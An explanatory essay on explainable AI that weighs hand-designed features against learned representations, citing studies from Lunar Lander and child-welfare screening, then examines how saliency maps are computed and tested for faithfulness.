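# Designed features or learned representations: what explanations of deep learning systems cost and deliver

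## The question and the argument for designed features

Deep learning systems are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a move in a game. Training adjusts the numbers in those calculations, often millions of them, and nobody writes down what each one stands for. The people who build or rely on such a system therefore often cannot say why it produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to supply the reasons. Engineers can design a network to work through quantities that people have chosen and named, so that explanations can use those names. Or they can let the network develop its own internal description of the input and try to interpret it afterwards. Naming the quantities takes work and may reduce performance, and researchers disagree about when it is worthwhile.

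The difference shows in Lunar Lander, a small computer game that is a standard exercise for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A program, or "agent", must land a rocket in a target area, and at each step it fires one of three engines or none. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) examines a moment when the ship is dropping fast and turning clockwise, and the trained agent fires the main engine. The question is why it fires that engine rather than the left one.

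One kind of answer is a saliency map, an image laid over the screen that marks the pixels that most affected the choice. If the marked patch covers the ship's body and one of its legs, the viewer still has to work out which property of the ship mattered, because the patch doesn't distinguish speed, tilt and nearness to the pad. The other kind of answer is a statement that firing the main engine makes a safe landing more likely than firing the left engine does, and that this difference alone outweighs everything in favour of the left engine. Lin and colleagues get such statements because their agent values each action through eight quantities they defined, including tilt, velocity, engine use and safe landing.

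The saliency map in this comparison is hypothetical because the agent in the paper receives the ship's position and velocity as numbers and has no access to the screen. The map would have to come from a similar agent trained on screen images.

The pixels are *raw input*, data as sensed or stored before anyone has interpreted them. "Distance to the landing pad" is a *designed feature*, which means that a person has defined it and someone computes it, labels it or has the network predict it. An agent trained on pixels would develop a *learned representation*, internal numbers that no one has named. A *concept* is a named property that people can judge present or absent in an input, such as "left leg on the pad". Saliency maps are usually *post-hoc explanations*, meaning that someone computes them for a model that was not trained to be explainable.

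*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model computed, and it is easy to confuse with truth about the world. For example, firing the main engine may make a safe landing more likely, but citing this to explain why the agent fired it is unfaithful if something else led the agent to fire it.

### How vision research gave up designing features

Designing features was a large part of computer vision research in the 2000s. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), papers that presented a new set of feature functions and the improved results were a prominent genre. SIFT (2004) and HOG (2005) were among the most successful of these designed features. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) divides an image into blocks and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each block. A separate classifier then learns to recognise objects from those records.

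The turn to learned features came in 2012, when a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs achieved substantially higher accuracy than its rivals in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Researchers argued over whether the result would carry over to the harder job of locating objects within a scene. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They kept an existing system's procedure for proposing candidate regions in a picture, but replaced its SIFT-based description of each region with 4,096 numbers from a trained network. On a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, mean average precision, the standard score for such tasks, rose from 35.1% to 53.7%. The features don't account for all of that gain, since a step that redraws the boxes around objects contributed 3.5 points and the network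 had already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The gain was still very large for a field where progress had slowed to small increments.

Learned representations also promised engineers less manual work. *Representation Learning* (2012) reports that much of the effort of applying machine learning went into preparing and transforming data by hand, and expresses the hope that reducing this work would lead to new applications sooner. In *The Death of Feature Engineering is Greatly Exaggerated*, Warden (2021) admits that he once regarded the remaining hand-made pipelines as legacy code awaiting replacement, but changed his mind after several years of working with product teams. Some of the labour only moved, from designing descriptors to designing network architectures and training procedures, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). Research attention moved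 too. Of the 259 papers on visual tools for machine learning that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020) sorted in *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, 31 were on improving the quality of data and six on improving the quality of features.

The field gave up some legibility when it moved from designed features to learned ones. People designed HOG, so they can say what each of its numbers measures. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, remarked that they understood much less about the learned features that were about to replace it. They searched the 256 units in one middle layer of a network for "grandmother cells", units that respond to every member of a class of objects and to nothing else. They found a few, but telling one class from another mostly took several units firing together, so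 naming the units one at a time would explain little about how the layer distinguishes classes.

A feature can be legible to an engineer without being useful to a pilot or a patient. For example, the strength of near-vertical edges in one block of an image is a designed feature, but few people would accept it as a reason for a decision. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) argues that developers engineer features to maximise performance, often without considering whether domain experts find them meaningful. A *meaningful feature* is one that the person receiving the explanation can understand and relate to the decision, whoever or whatever produced it. Learned features outperformed SIFT and HOG, but those were designed for performance, so the result does not show how features designed for explanation would fare.

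### The argument in premises

Lin and colleagues concede that it can be controversial to hand engineered features to a deep network. Their defence takes up one paragraph, headed "In Defense of Manually-Designed Features", and comes down to four premises:

1. Without meaningful features, an explanation must take the form of a visualization on top of low-level input, such as a saliency map.
2. Such visualizations have their uses, but they may not relate adequately to human concepts, they require subjective interpretation, and they can offer limited insight.
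3. Meaningful features allow better explanations.
4. In many applications meaningful features already exist, or domain experts and engineers can supply them with reasonable effort.

The conclusion is that in many applications that can benefit from informative explanations, the features are useful enough to justify the cost of acquiring them. This conclusion also assumes that the features keep their stated meaning inside the network and that using them loses little performance. The paragraph doesn't state these two assumptions, but the experiments in the same paper are relevant to them.

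Premise 1, that the only alternative is a picture over the input, is the most vulnerable as worded because it says "must". A single network trained without designed features would be a counterexample if somebody could explain its decisions faithfully in words or named quantities. A defender could reply that if a researcher finds a unit in a trained network that tracks tilt, then tilt is now a meaningful feature of that network, and the premise survives. But that reply undermines the case for manual design, because the paragraph's heading is about *manually designed* features, while its premises are about *meaningful* ones. If people can find meaningful features in a network after training, all four premises could be true and there would still be no case for designing features by hand. The important finding would therefore be a learned representation that people can name reliably, with names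 that match what the network computes, and with less work than design would take.

The complaint against visualizations in premise 2 is hedged with "may" and "can", so one illuminating saliency map does not refute it. Refuting it would take studies that consistently show viewers reading the same maps in the same way, and using them to predict a system's behaviour or catch its mistakes about as well as they could with named quantities. Any such comparison also has to separate the lander statement's use of the word "landing" from its contrast between one engine and another, because this kind of contrast may not need designed features. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* presents VisionMask, a method that trains an explainer to contrast an agent's chosen action with the alternatives in the same situation, using self-supervision (no human labels). We would learn little about features from a study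 that compared a contrastive sentence with a non-contrastive map.

Premise 3, that meaningful features allow better explanations, is a claim about the people who receive the explanations. It fails if those people understand the system no better, or work with it no better, than people who get a saliency map or no explanation. Lin and colleagues support the premise with case studies, but they designed the features and interpreted the explanations themselves. Some explanations matched their intuition and others exposed a flaw in the agent's reasoning, which is encouraging, but they leave user studies to future work.

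Whether features come at reasonable cost (premise 4) depends heavily on the domain. The lander's eight features are easy to extract because the simulator already tracks the ship. A real car has no such source. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) reports that labelled data for common and critical traffic scenarios are limited because they are expensive to acquire, and sometimes for ethical reasons. A feature such as "collision imminent" needs examples of a car about to hit someone, and since nobody can collect a large set of real recordings of this, simulation has to supply them. Difficulty in one domain does not refute the premise, which concerns "many" applications. The premise would fail if defining, labelling, checking and maintaining features took more work than the features were worth in most of the places where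 people want explanations.

The assumption about meaning could fail if, during training, a number labelled "tilt" comes to encode other information that helps with the decision. The explanation would then give that quantity the wrong name. Lin and colleagues construct their explanations so that the features' contributions add up exactly to the preference being explained, a property they call soundness, but the sum would be exact even if a feature were mislabelled. They also compare the agent's predictions with simulated outcomes and find small errors by the end of training, which is better evidence that the labels are right. Refuting the assumption would require finding features that predict outcomes accurately but still carry information their labels don't cover.

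The evidence on performance is mixed. Lin and colleagues found no loss in two simple control games and results as good or better in a strategy game. In MIT's *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, the researcher Zytek says that retraining a model for child-welfare screeners on interpretable features alone barely reduced its performance. These are the researchers' own reports, and in the games, at least, the quantities that mattered were already available as numbers. In vision, by contrast, the learned representation beat the hand-written descriptors by about 15 points, even without the step that redraws the boxes. If a similar gap recurred wherever the input is an image or a sound, the argument for designed features would apply only to domains with ready-made records, even setting aside the broader claim that hand-built knowledge always loses in the long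 run.

### Where a designed feature can enter

How much trouble either assumption causes depends on where in the system the feature sits.

It can be the input. A piece of code outside the network computes tilt and distance and passes them on, and the network receives nothing else. Much of reinforcement learning worked like this before deep networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the estimated value of a situation *s* is a weighted sum of its features:

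v(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

Each φ is a feature, such as a distance or a velocity, and each θ is a weight that the algorithm learns. Lin and colleagues write the more general version as Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a)), where F lists the features of taking action *a* in situation *s* and C is any learned function that combines them into a value. Each feature has a definite meaning as an input, because the code that computes it defines it. The risk is to performance, because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the algorithm cannot recover information that poor features leave out. If a designer forgets to include wind, for example, no amount of training will teach the agent to allow for it, unless another feature indirectly reveals it. Someone also has to supply the features for every decision, for as long as the system is in use.

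Designed features can instead form an intermediate layer. The network estimates the named features from the raw input and computes its decision only from those estimates. The designer then needs the features' true values only during training. Information that the layer omits still cannot reach the decision. However, the network learns its own way of estimating a feature such as tilt, so the designer has to test whether the estimate actually measures tilt.

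The loosest arrangement requires the network to predict the feature alongside its decision. Other internal numbers can still influence the decision, so there is less reason to expect performance to drop, but explanations based on the feature become less faithful. Lin and colleagues observe that differences in predicted futures cannot by themselves soundly explain an agent's preference, because the agent may not use those predictions when it decides. For example, an agent could predict a safe landing with perfect accuracy and still choose which engine to fire for other reasons.

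Their lander agent closes that gap by using the predictions as the intermediate layer. It learns to predict how each of the eight features will accumulate if it keeps flying the way it does, and it computes the value of each action from these eight predictions alone. Its choice of engine is therefore computed partly from the "safe landing" prediction, whatever that prediction has come to represent inside the network.

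## What makes a feature meaningful

A network can use a feature exactly as labeled and still produce an explanation that the reader cannot use. This problem does not appear in the lander, because "tilt" and "velocity" suit the programmer and the reader equally well. In most other applications, designers and users have different vocabularies.

A texture statistic from a medical scan might measure how often a dark pixel sits beside a slightly lighter one. A person designed the formula and anyone can inspect it, but a patient learns nothing from hearing that the value is high.

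A unit in a trained network might respond strongly whenever a photograph contains a wheel. Nobody designed it, but anyone who sees the photographs that activate it can name it, and "it has wheels" is a good reason for calling something a car. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites early work suggesting that single units may encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge", though many researchers now think that networks spread each feature over several units. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialist knowledge looked at images for each learned feature and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. A "yes" means that the student saw a pattern, but that pattern may not be a sensible reason for a decision.

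Putting a feature into words doesn't guarantee that it will be easy to understand either. One model used by child welfare staff had a feature that read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The words are ordinary, but the reader has to work out what it would mean for a child's role to be "sibling" and then negate it.

### The properties a feature can have

Researchers often treat "designed" and "meaningful" as the same thing, or leave the matter vague. *The Need for Interpretable Features* reviews 106 papers, published since 2015 in 19 leading venues, that mention machine learning and interpretable features. Of these, 47 mention such features without elaborating. Another 49 claim to generate them, but only 18 offer a concrete definition. Across the whole set, 30 papers give some definition or measure, and seven of those define interpretable features as ones that humans selected or engineered,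 or ones that resemble them. Only one paper measured interpretability with users. It asked 35 people to calculate each feature's value on new data using its formula, which mainly tests their arithmetic.

The paper's proposal starts from who needs the explanation. Developers want a model that performs well, and theorists want to know how models work, so both usually need features in the form the model uses. Decision makers, such as doctors or social workers, use the model's output in their jobs, and impacted users, such as patients or applicants, are affected by it. Both groups usually need features that match how they already think about the case. Ethicists, who examine fairness and accountability, may need either form.

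The taxonomy then separates ten properties. Most of the examples below concern a model that predicts a car's top speed, or come from the research team's own projects.

| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower | Colour of the car |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without error | "Colour is blue: TRUE" | "Colour: blue", in a regression |
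| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Normalised horsepower | Plain horsepower |
| Readable | The user can tell what it refers to | Age | "x12" |
| Human-worded | It has the user's natural phrasing | "Gender: male" | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | The user can reason about it as a real-world quantity | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The user has reason to think it relates to the outcome | Horsepower | Parents' missing date of birth |
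| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea the user already has | Participation in a course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | The user can trace it to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the full trace | An estimated value with no flag |
| Simulatable | The user could recalculate it | Total miles travelled per year | "Test grade over time" |

Some properties require others. A human-worded feature is always readable, a model-ready feature is always model-compatible, and a simulatable feature is always trackable, but the reverse does not hold. For example, "test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from test grades, but it is not simulatable because it could be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

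A feature can be understandable or meaningful without being both. Everyone understands a car's colour, but it does not help predict the car's top speed. Normalised horsepower is related to speed, but a driver would learn very little from a value such as −0.4. In the taxonomy, "meaningful" refers only to a feature's link to the outcome, whereas the argument for designed features requires them to be understandable as well.

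Engineers often destroy these properties when they transform features to suit the model. One patch of land in a Colorado forest dataset has an elevation of 3,179 metres. Standardising the column, which replaces each value with its distance from the average in standard deviations, turns this into 0.784. Sorting elevations into bands of equal width turns it into "medium (2525m–3192m)", while sorting them by ecological zone turns it into "subalpine", which a forester can use. One-hot encoding, which replaces a category with a true-or-false column for each possible value, produces phrases like "gender is male: TRUE". Developers can reverse many of these steps before showing an explanation.

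Converting a model's features back into more readable ones can do harm, because the explanation then uses terms that the model did not. *The Need for Interpretable Features* gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending and raises the risk score for Black people. A developer could fold race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", which would make the explanation easier to read but hide the most important thing about the model.

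### What users struggled with in practice

The best-documented case comes from child welfare, where screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse the agency should investigate. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with these decisions. The model uses 461 features to predict how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. It is a regression, a weighted sum of the features, so by the usual standards it is about as interpretable as a model can be.

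Zytek and colleagues tested explanations that showed how much each feature raised or lowered the score, first with 12 data and social scientists and then with 13 screeners. One participant found the true-or-false values hard to interpret, so the team replaced entries like "child has siblings: FALSE" with "child does not have siblings". Age was also a problem because the model had one feature for age in years and others for age bands, so a band could contribute a lot while age in years contributed nothing. The team merged such features into a single entry and added their contributions, which keeps the total exact.

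Better wording could not fix every feature. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". Perhaps agencies hold fewer details on families they have rarely dealt with, but the chart did not show why the score fell. The developer would have to drop the feature or explain the correlation.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* attributes most of the confusion and distrust in this project to the features, rather than to the model or the type of explanation. The comments fit that claim, but Zytek and colleagues sorted only 12 answers from screeners who had little trust in a score. Three answers mentioned something important that the model did not use, three disagreed with the score, two objected to a factor's weight, two described the information as confusing and two asked for more. The team also did not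 compare the same model with and without clearer features, or measure whether the screeners made better decisions.

In a cybersecurity project, analysts found the raw data more useful than the designed features. Some malicious software generates a long list of internet addresses and tries them until one connects. The attacker uses the same algorithm to generate the list and registers one of the addresses. The team's model detected this behavior from features such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the addresses. But the analysts then had to investigate particular addresses, so they needed the DNS logs, which record the addresses each computer has tried to look up.

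The analysts' experience with log lines challenges the premise that explanations without meaningful features must be visualizations over low-level input. Log lines are low-level input, and the analysts had no trouble reading them. The difficulty was finding the few relevant lines, which required tracing each feature back to the data behind it.

Doctors wanted a similar link between features and the original records. For *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with two cardiac intensive care physicians and four cardiology residents at a children's hospital on a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. Its features summarised each vital sign over a period by statistics such as the mean, standard deviation or slope. The doctors were used to reading the signals themselves, and all six wanted to check the original records behind any feature that interested them. One said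 doing this by hand, without any clues, would take 10 to 20 minutes.

The doctors did not reject the aggregates outright. They agreed that unfamiliar ones should come with a normal range. Most of these features had no established range, so Cheng and colleagues proposed calculating ranges from similar patients.

In online education, by contrast, abstract features were the most useful, provided that users could see where the concepts came from. One such feature, "participation", combines hours of video watched with homework attempts. A teacher deciding how to improve a course has little use for a record of every click, while a doctor may need to see exactly when a pulse changed. Designers therefore need to know what the user will do with an explanation to choose the right level of detail.

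### Measuring readability

Those projects relied mainly on interviews and comments. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire that people can fill in for each feature before anyone trains a model. They validated it with 1,440 participants and found that the questions formed two groups, one about what the feature means and how it is measured, and the other about how it relates to the outcome. These groups closely match the distinction between understandable and meaningful features, although Rossberg and colleagues wrote the questions with similar categories in mind. The scale measures how well people *think* they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they do.

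*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) then used such ratings to select features, penalizing those that people find hard to understand. The team's *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) tested the resulting explanations with members of the public. One dataset concerned which phone customers would switch provider, and the other which patients smoked. For each dataset, one model used the five most informative features. A second model used the five that people had rated most understandable among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, this replaced two laboratory measurements with age and weight.

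Both models were about 75% accurate on both datasets after adjusting for unequal group sizes. Cutting the list to five features may have lowered accuracy more than choosing readable features did, since a similar model with all 24 medical features reached 83%.

Participants who saw two explanations side by side chose the one with more understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the phone data and 71.5% for the medical data. Other participants rated explanations individually on a scale from 10 to 50, and their ratings differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, neither statistically significant. The side-by-side result is encouraging, but it shows which explanation people felt they understood better, and Rossberg and colleagues did not test what people understood.

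The selected features were also imperfect reasons. Both smoking models used height, which everybody understands but few people would cite as evidence that someone smokes. An understandable feature can also be badly worded. In one explanation, participants read that a customer would leave partly because "their Tech Support is no".

### Who decides what can count as a reason

Even a list of clear and relevant features can leave out something that matters. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a hiring algorithm that rejects an applicant called Nora. The algorithm describes candidates by their age, education, gender and time in previous employment. If Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, and her society believes that this should count in hiring, an explanation in terms of those four features cannot include her circumstances.

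Kasirzadeh argues that Nora was unsuccessful partly because of which features were chosen and how they were measured, since different choices might have led to a different result. She calls this a *representational explanation*. It raises a serious objection to designed features, because whoever writes the list decides in advance what can count as a reason. Even if the contributions of the four features added up exactly to Nora's score, which would make the explanation sound in Lin and colleagues' sense, Nora would still not learn that the list was the problem.

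Learned representations involve such choices too. Kasirzadeh herself says that any machine learning system needs a commitment about which features are relevant, "even if it is not explicitly acknowledged". If a company gives a network Nora's whole CV, someone has still chosen to use CVs, selected the past employees whose records the network learns from, and decided what counts as good performance. Training then determines which patterns in the CV affect the score, and nobody writes them down.

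Naming those patterns afterwards requires further choices. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units out of many. Williams and colleagues note that the number of features it produces depends on the experimenter's settings, and that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one division into features over another. They question whether a single correct division exists.

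This reply only partly answers the objection. If Nora's CV mentions her circumstances, a network that reads the whole document could take them into account, but the four-feature model could not. *The Need for Interpretable Features* acknowledges a related drawback, that limiting a model to features people already find meaningful prevents it from discovering unexpected patterns. But a written list of features gives people something to dispute. Nora can see that gender is on it and object. If a network inferred her gender from the name of her school, she couldn't object until someone discovered that it had.

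## Saliency maps and what they can show

A saliency map is one way to find a hidden dependence like that. If a map over the words of Nora's CV marked the name of her school, somebody would at least know where to start asking questions. Lin and colleagues argue that maps offer limited insight. How far they are right depends partly on the method, because maps that look alike can measure different things.

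### How the maps are made

The simplest maps use gradients. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score for "goldfinch". The gradient for one pixel is the rate at which that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but it is roughly linear for very small changes to one photograph, and the gradients act as the weights. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value.

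Maps like this tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Grad-CAM* (2016) gets a smoother picture by working with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the photograph. The method computes the gradient of the class score S with respect to every cell of every channel Aᵏ, and averages the gradients within each channel to get a single weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves the places that count in favour of the class:

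map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … + αₙAⁿ)

The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so stretching it to full size gives a soft blob.

Another approach is to damage part of the input and see what changes. Covering a region with a grey square is the easiest way, but the square introduces edges and a colour of its own. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, point out that it might make a classifier more confident that it has a picture of an elephant. They used a blur instead, on agents that play Atari video games from the screen. They take one frame, 80 pixels square, and blend a blurred copy into it around a single point. The agent then processes the damaged frame, and the importance of that point is half the sum of the squared changes in the agent's scores for its possible actions:

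importance(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame blurred around point (i, j), and π is the list of action scores. Blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurs per frame. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this blur but measures the change in an inner layer of the agent.

Integrated gradients correct a specific fault in plain gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its value climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant, even though raising x from 0 is what brought the output up to 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information,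 such as a black image, and to accumulate the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input x. The contribution of pixel i to the output F is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This always works out, however many pixels there are:

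IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice they approximate the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

Attribution methods can divide the same total differently. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the two numbers could change, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one method is somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, any black pixel in the input gets a contribution of zero, however much the network depends on it, because the formula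 multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value.

Lin and colleagues complain that the saliency methods applied to game-playing agents lack clear semantics and therefore any notion of soundness. That criticism is fair for blur maps, whose values don't add up to anything in particular, but it doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which Lin and colleagues themselves adapted to compare two actions. The contributions of ten thousand pixels can add up to a score just as exactly as the contributions of eight designed features can. The pixel contributions are harder to interpret, though, because a single pixel doesn't mean anything to the reader the way a feature such as "safe landing" does.

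### Where and what

Suppose three networks all recognise the same photograph of a goldfinch with its wings spread, and hiding the wing lowers the score in each of them. One network relies on the yellow of the wing, another on the wing's outline, and the third on the thistles visible between the feathers, because most of its training photographs showed goldfinches feeding on thistles. Hiding the wing removes all three, so the map highlights the wing in every case. The thistle network may well fail when a goldfinch lands on a fence, but most viewers would be satisfied with its map, which does not show that the network relies on thistles.

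Telling the networks apart takes a different experiment, one that changes a single property and leaves the rest alone. Repainting the wing grey, redrawing its outline or replacing the thistles with sky should each lower the score of just one network. But the experimenter must already have thought of colour, outline and background as candidates. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) make the same point more generally in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, arguing that many concepts can correspond to the same set of pixels, so a change in the pixels doesn't show which concept mattered.

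Some methods also discard clues about which features mattered in their last step. A gradient map starts with separate values for red, green and blue, which might have shown that colour was important, and then keeps only the largest. Grad-CAM starts with separate channels, one of which might respond to yellow and another to curved edges, and then adds them together. Keeping these separate would help a little, but "more red at this pixel would raise the score" is still far from "the bird has a red wing".

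### Does the map depend on the network?

A saliency map may not even show where in an image the network found its evidence. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing maps by destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes. They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

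Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as more of the network was randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. This method computes a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also stayed almost the same.

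With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by size of contribution remained similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues included the sign of each contribution, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. The outline remained because the formula includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which equals the photograph when the baseline is black, so the photograph shows through whatever the gradients are.

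Their other test shuffled the labels on the training pictures. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set but doing no better than chance on new pictures. Given a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. Adebayo and colleagues also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network, and found them strikingly similar. People expect the evidence for a bird to lie along its edges, so an edge drawing looks like a good explanation.

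Later work mostly supports this division between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomization and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on HiT, a newer image classifier meant to be interpretable patch by patch, and found that its maps also changed greatly. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish that, because a pattern of random noise computed from the weights would also pass. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for a map, although failing is strong evidence against it.

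Scores that try to measure faithfulness directly have not settled the matter. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, which hides parts of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. They used mathematical metrics of fidelity, robustness, conciseness and how well the map locates the object. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed both of the 2018 tests, scored best, but Grad-CAM did most to improve the abilities of the 166 participants. An edge drawing may score well on robustness and conciseness because it is stable and sparse, even if it has little to do with the network. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given up on such scores in 2017. They argued that when a score drops after someone alters the "important" pixels, the map may be right, or the altered picture may just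 be unlike those the network was trained on.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* criticises blur maps for testing one spot at a time, which ignores how parts of the screen work together. For example, if either of two cues is enough for a decision, blurring just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The paper's newer method, VisionMask, learns to draw one map for each possible action. Its training target is that the agent chooses that action when given only the marked region, and has no preference when given only the rest. The paper reports better faithfulness than five earlier methods across six environments, including *Super Mario Bros* and a driving simulator. These are the developers' own results, and some advantage is expected because the training target closely resembles the definition of faithfulness used for the scores. The output is also still a region of pixels, so the improvement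 is only in showing where the important information is.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues tested the conclusions people draw from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers on game-playing agents and found 46 claims about behaviour that cited the maps as evidence. Forty of these proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, beyond saying where it was "focusing". Only three came with any further experiment. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

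They then ran their own experiments with versions of two Atari games that let them edit the state of the game, such as the position of an enemy, while keeping the screen plausible. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. The pattern also didn't persist when they reflected the scene, including the ball and paddle.

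Watching saliency maps of *Amidar*, a game that resembles *Pac-Man*, gave the false impression that enemies lit up as they came close to the player. This impression led Atrey and colleagues to investigate. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to the next. When they moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlation almost disappeared, with coefficients between −0.063 and 0.039.

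The maps also highlighted the displayed score, often as brightly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, and how much worse depended on which change they made, but the score's brightness over time hardly differed. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.274.

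Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. Their evidence supports this, though it counts more against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The *Breakout* agent may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, in which case the map was accurate and the mistake was to infer that the agent aims at tunnels. In *Amidar*, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but could not show how. The experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, although the results were similar for gradient, blur and object-based maps.

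### What a map can find

Someone designing features for an *Amidar* agent would probably leave out the digits of the displayed score, since a good player has no use for them. An agent restricted to those features would never have learned to rely on the score, which is an advantage of designing them. When a network has learned from pixels, someone needs to find out what it relies on, and a saliency map can show this without a list of candidate features.

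The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew what the maps should show. They trained agents to imitate an expert player in three games and added a row of pixels at the top of the screen, which encoded the expert's next move for some agents and held random values for the controls. All of the agents played at least as well as a human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games. Such maps show where the pixels that influence an agent are, but not what the agent detects there. That limitation does not matter here because the strip contains only the added pixels.

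Maps also helped Greydanus and colleagues work out why some agents played badly. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, partly trained agents depended on the corridors of the maze and hardly at all on the ghosts. The maps did not show why, but they led the researchers to check the reward and discover that agents were not penalized when a ghost caught them. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classes saliency maps for agents as tools for developers and experts, who, unlike a rejected job applicant, can follow up a lead like this.

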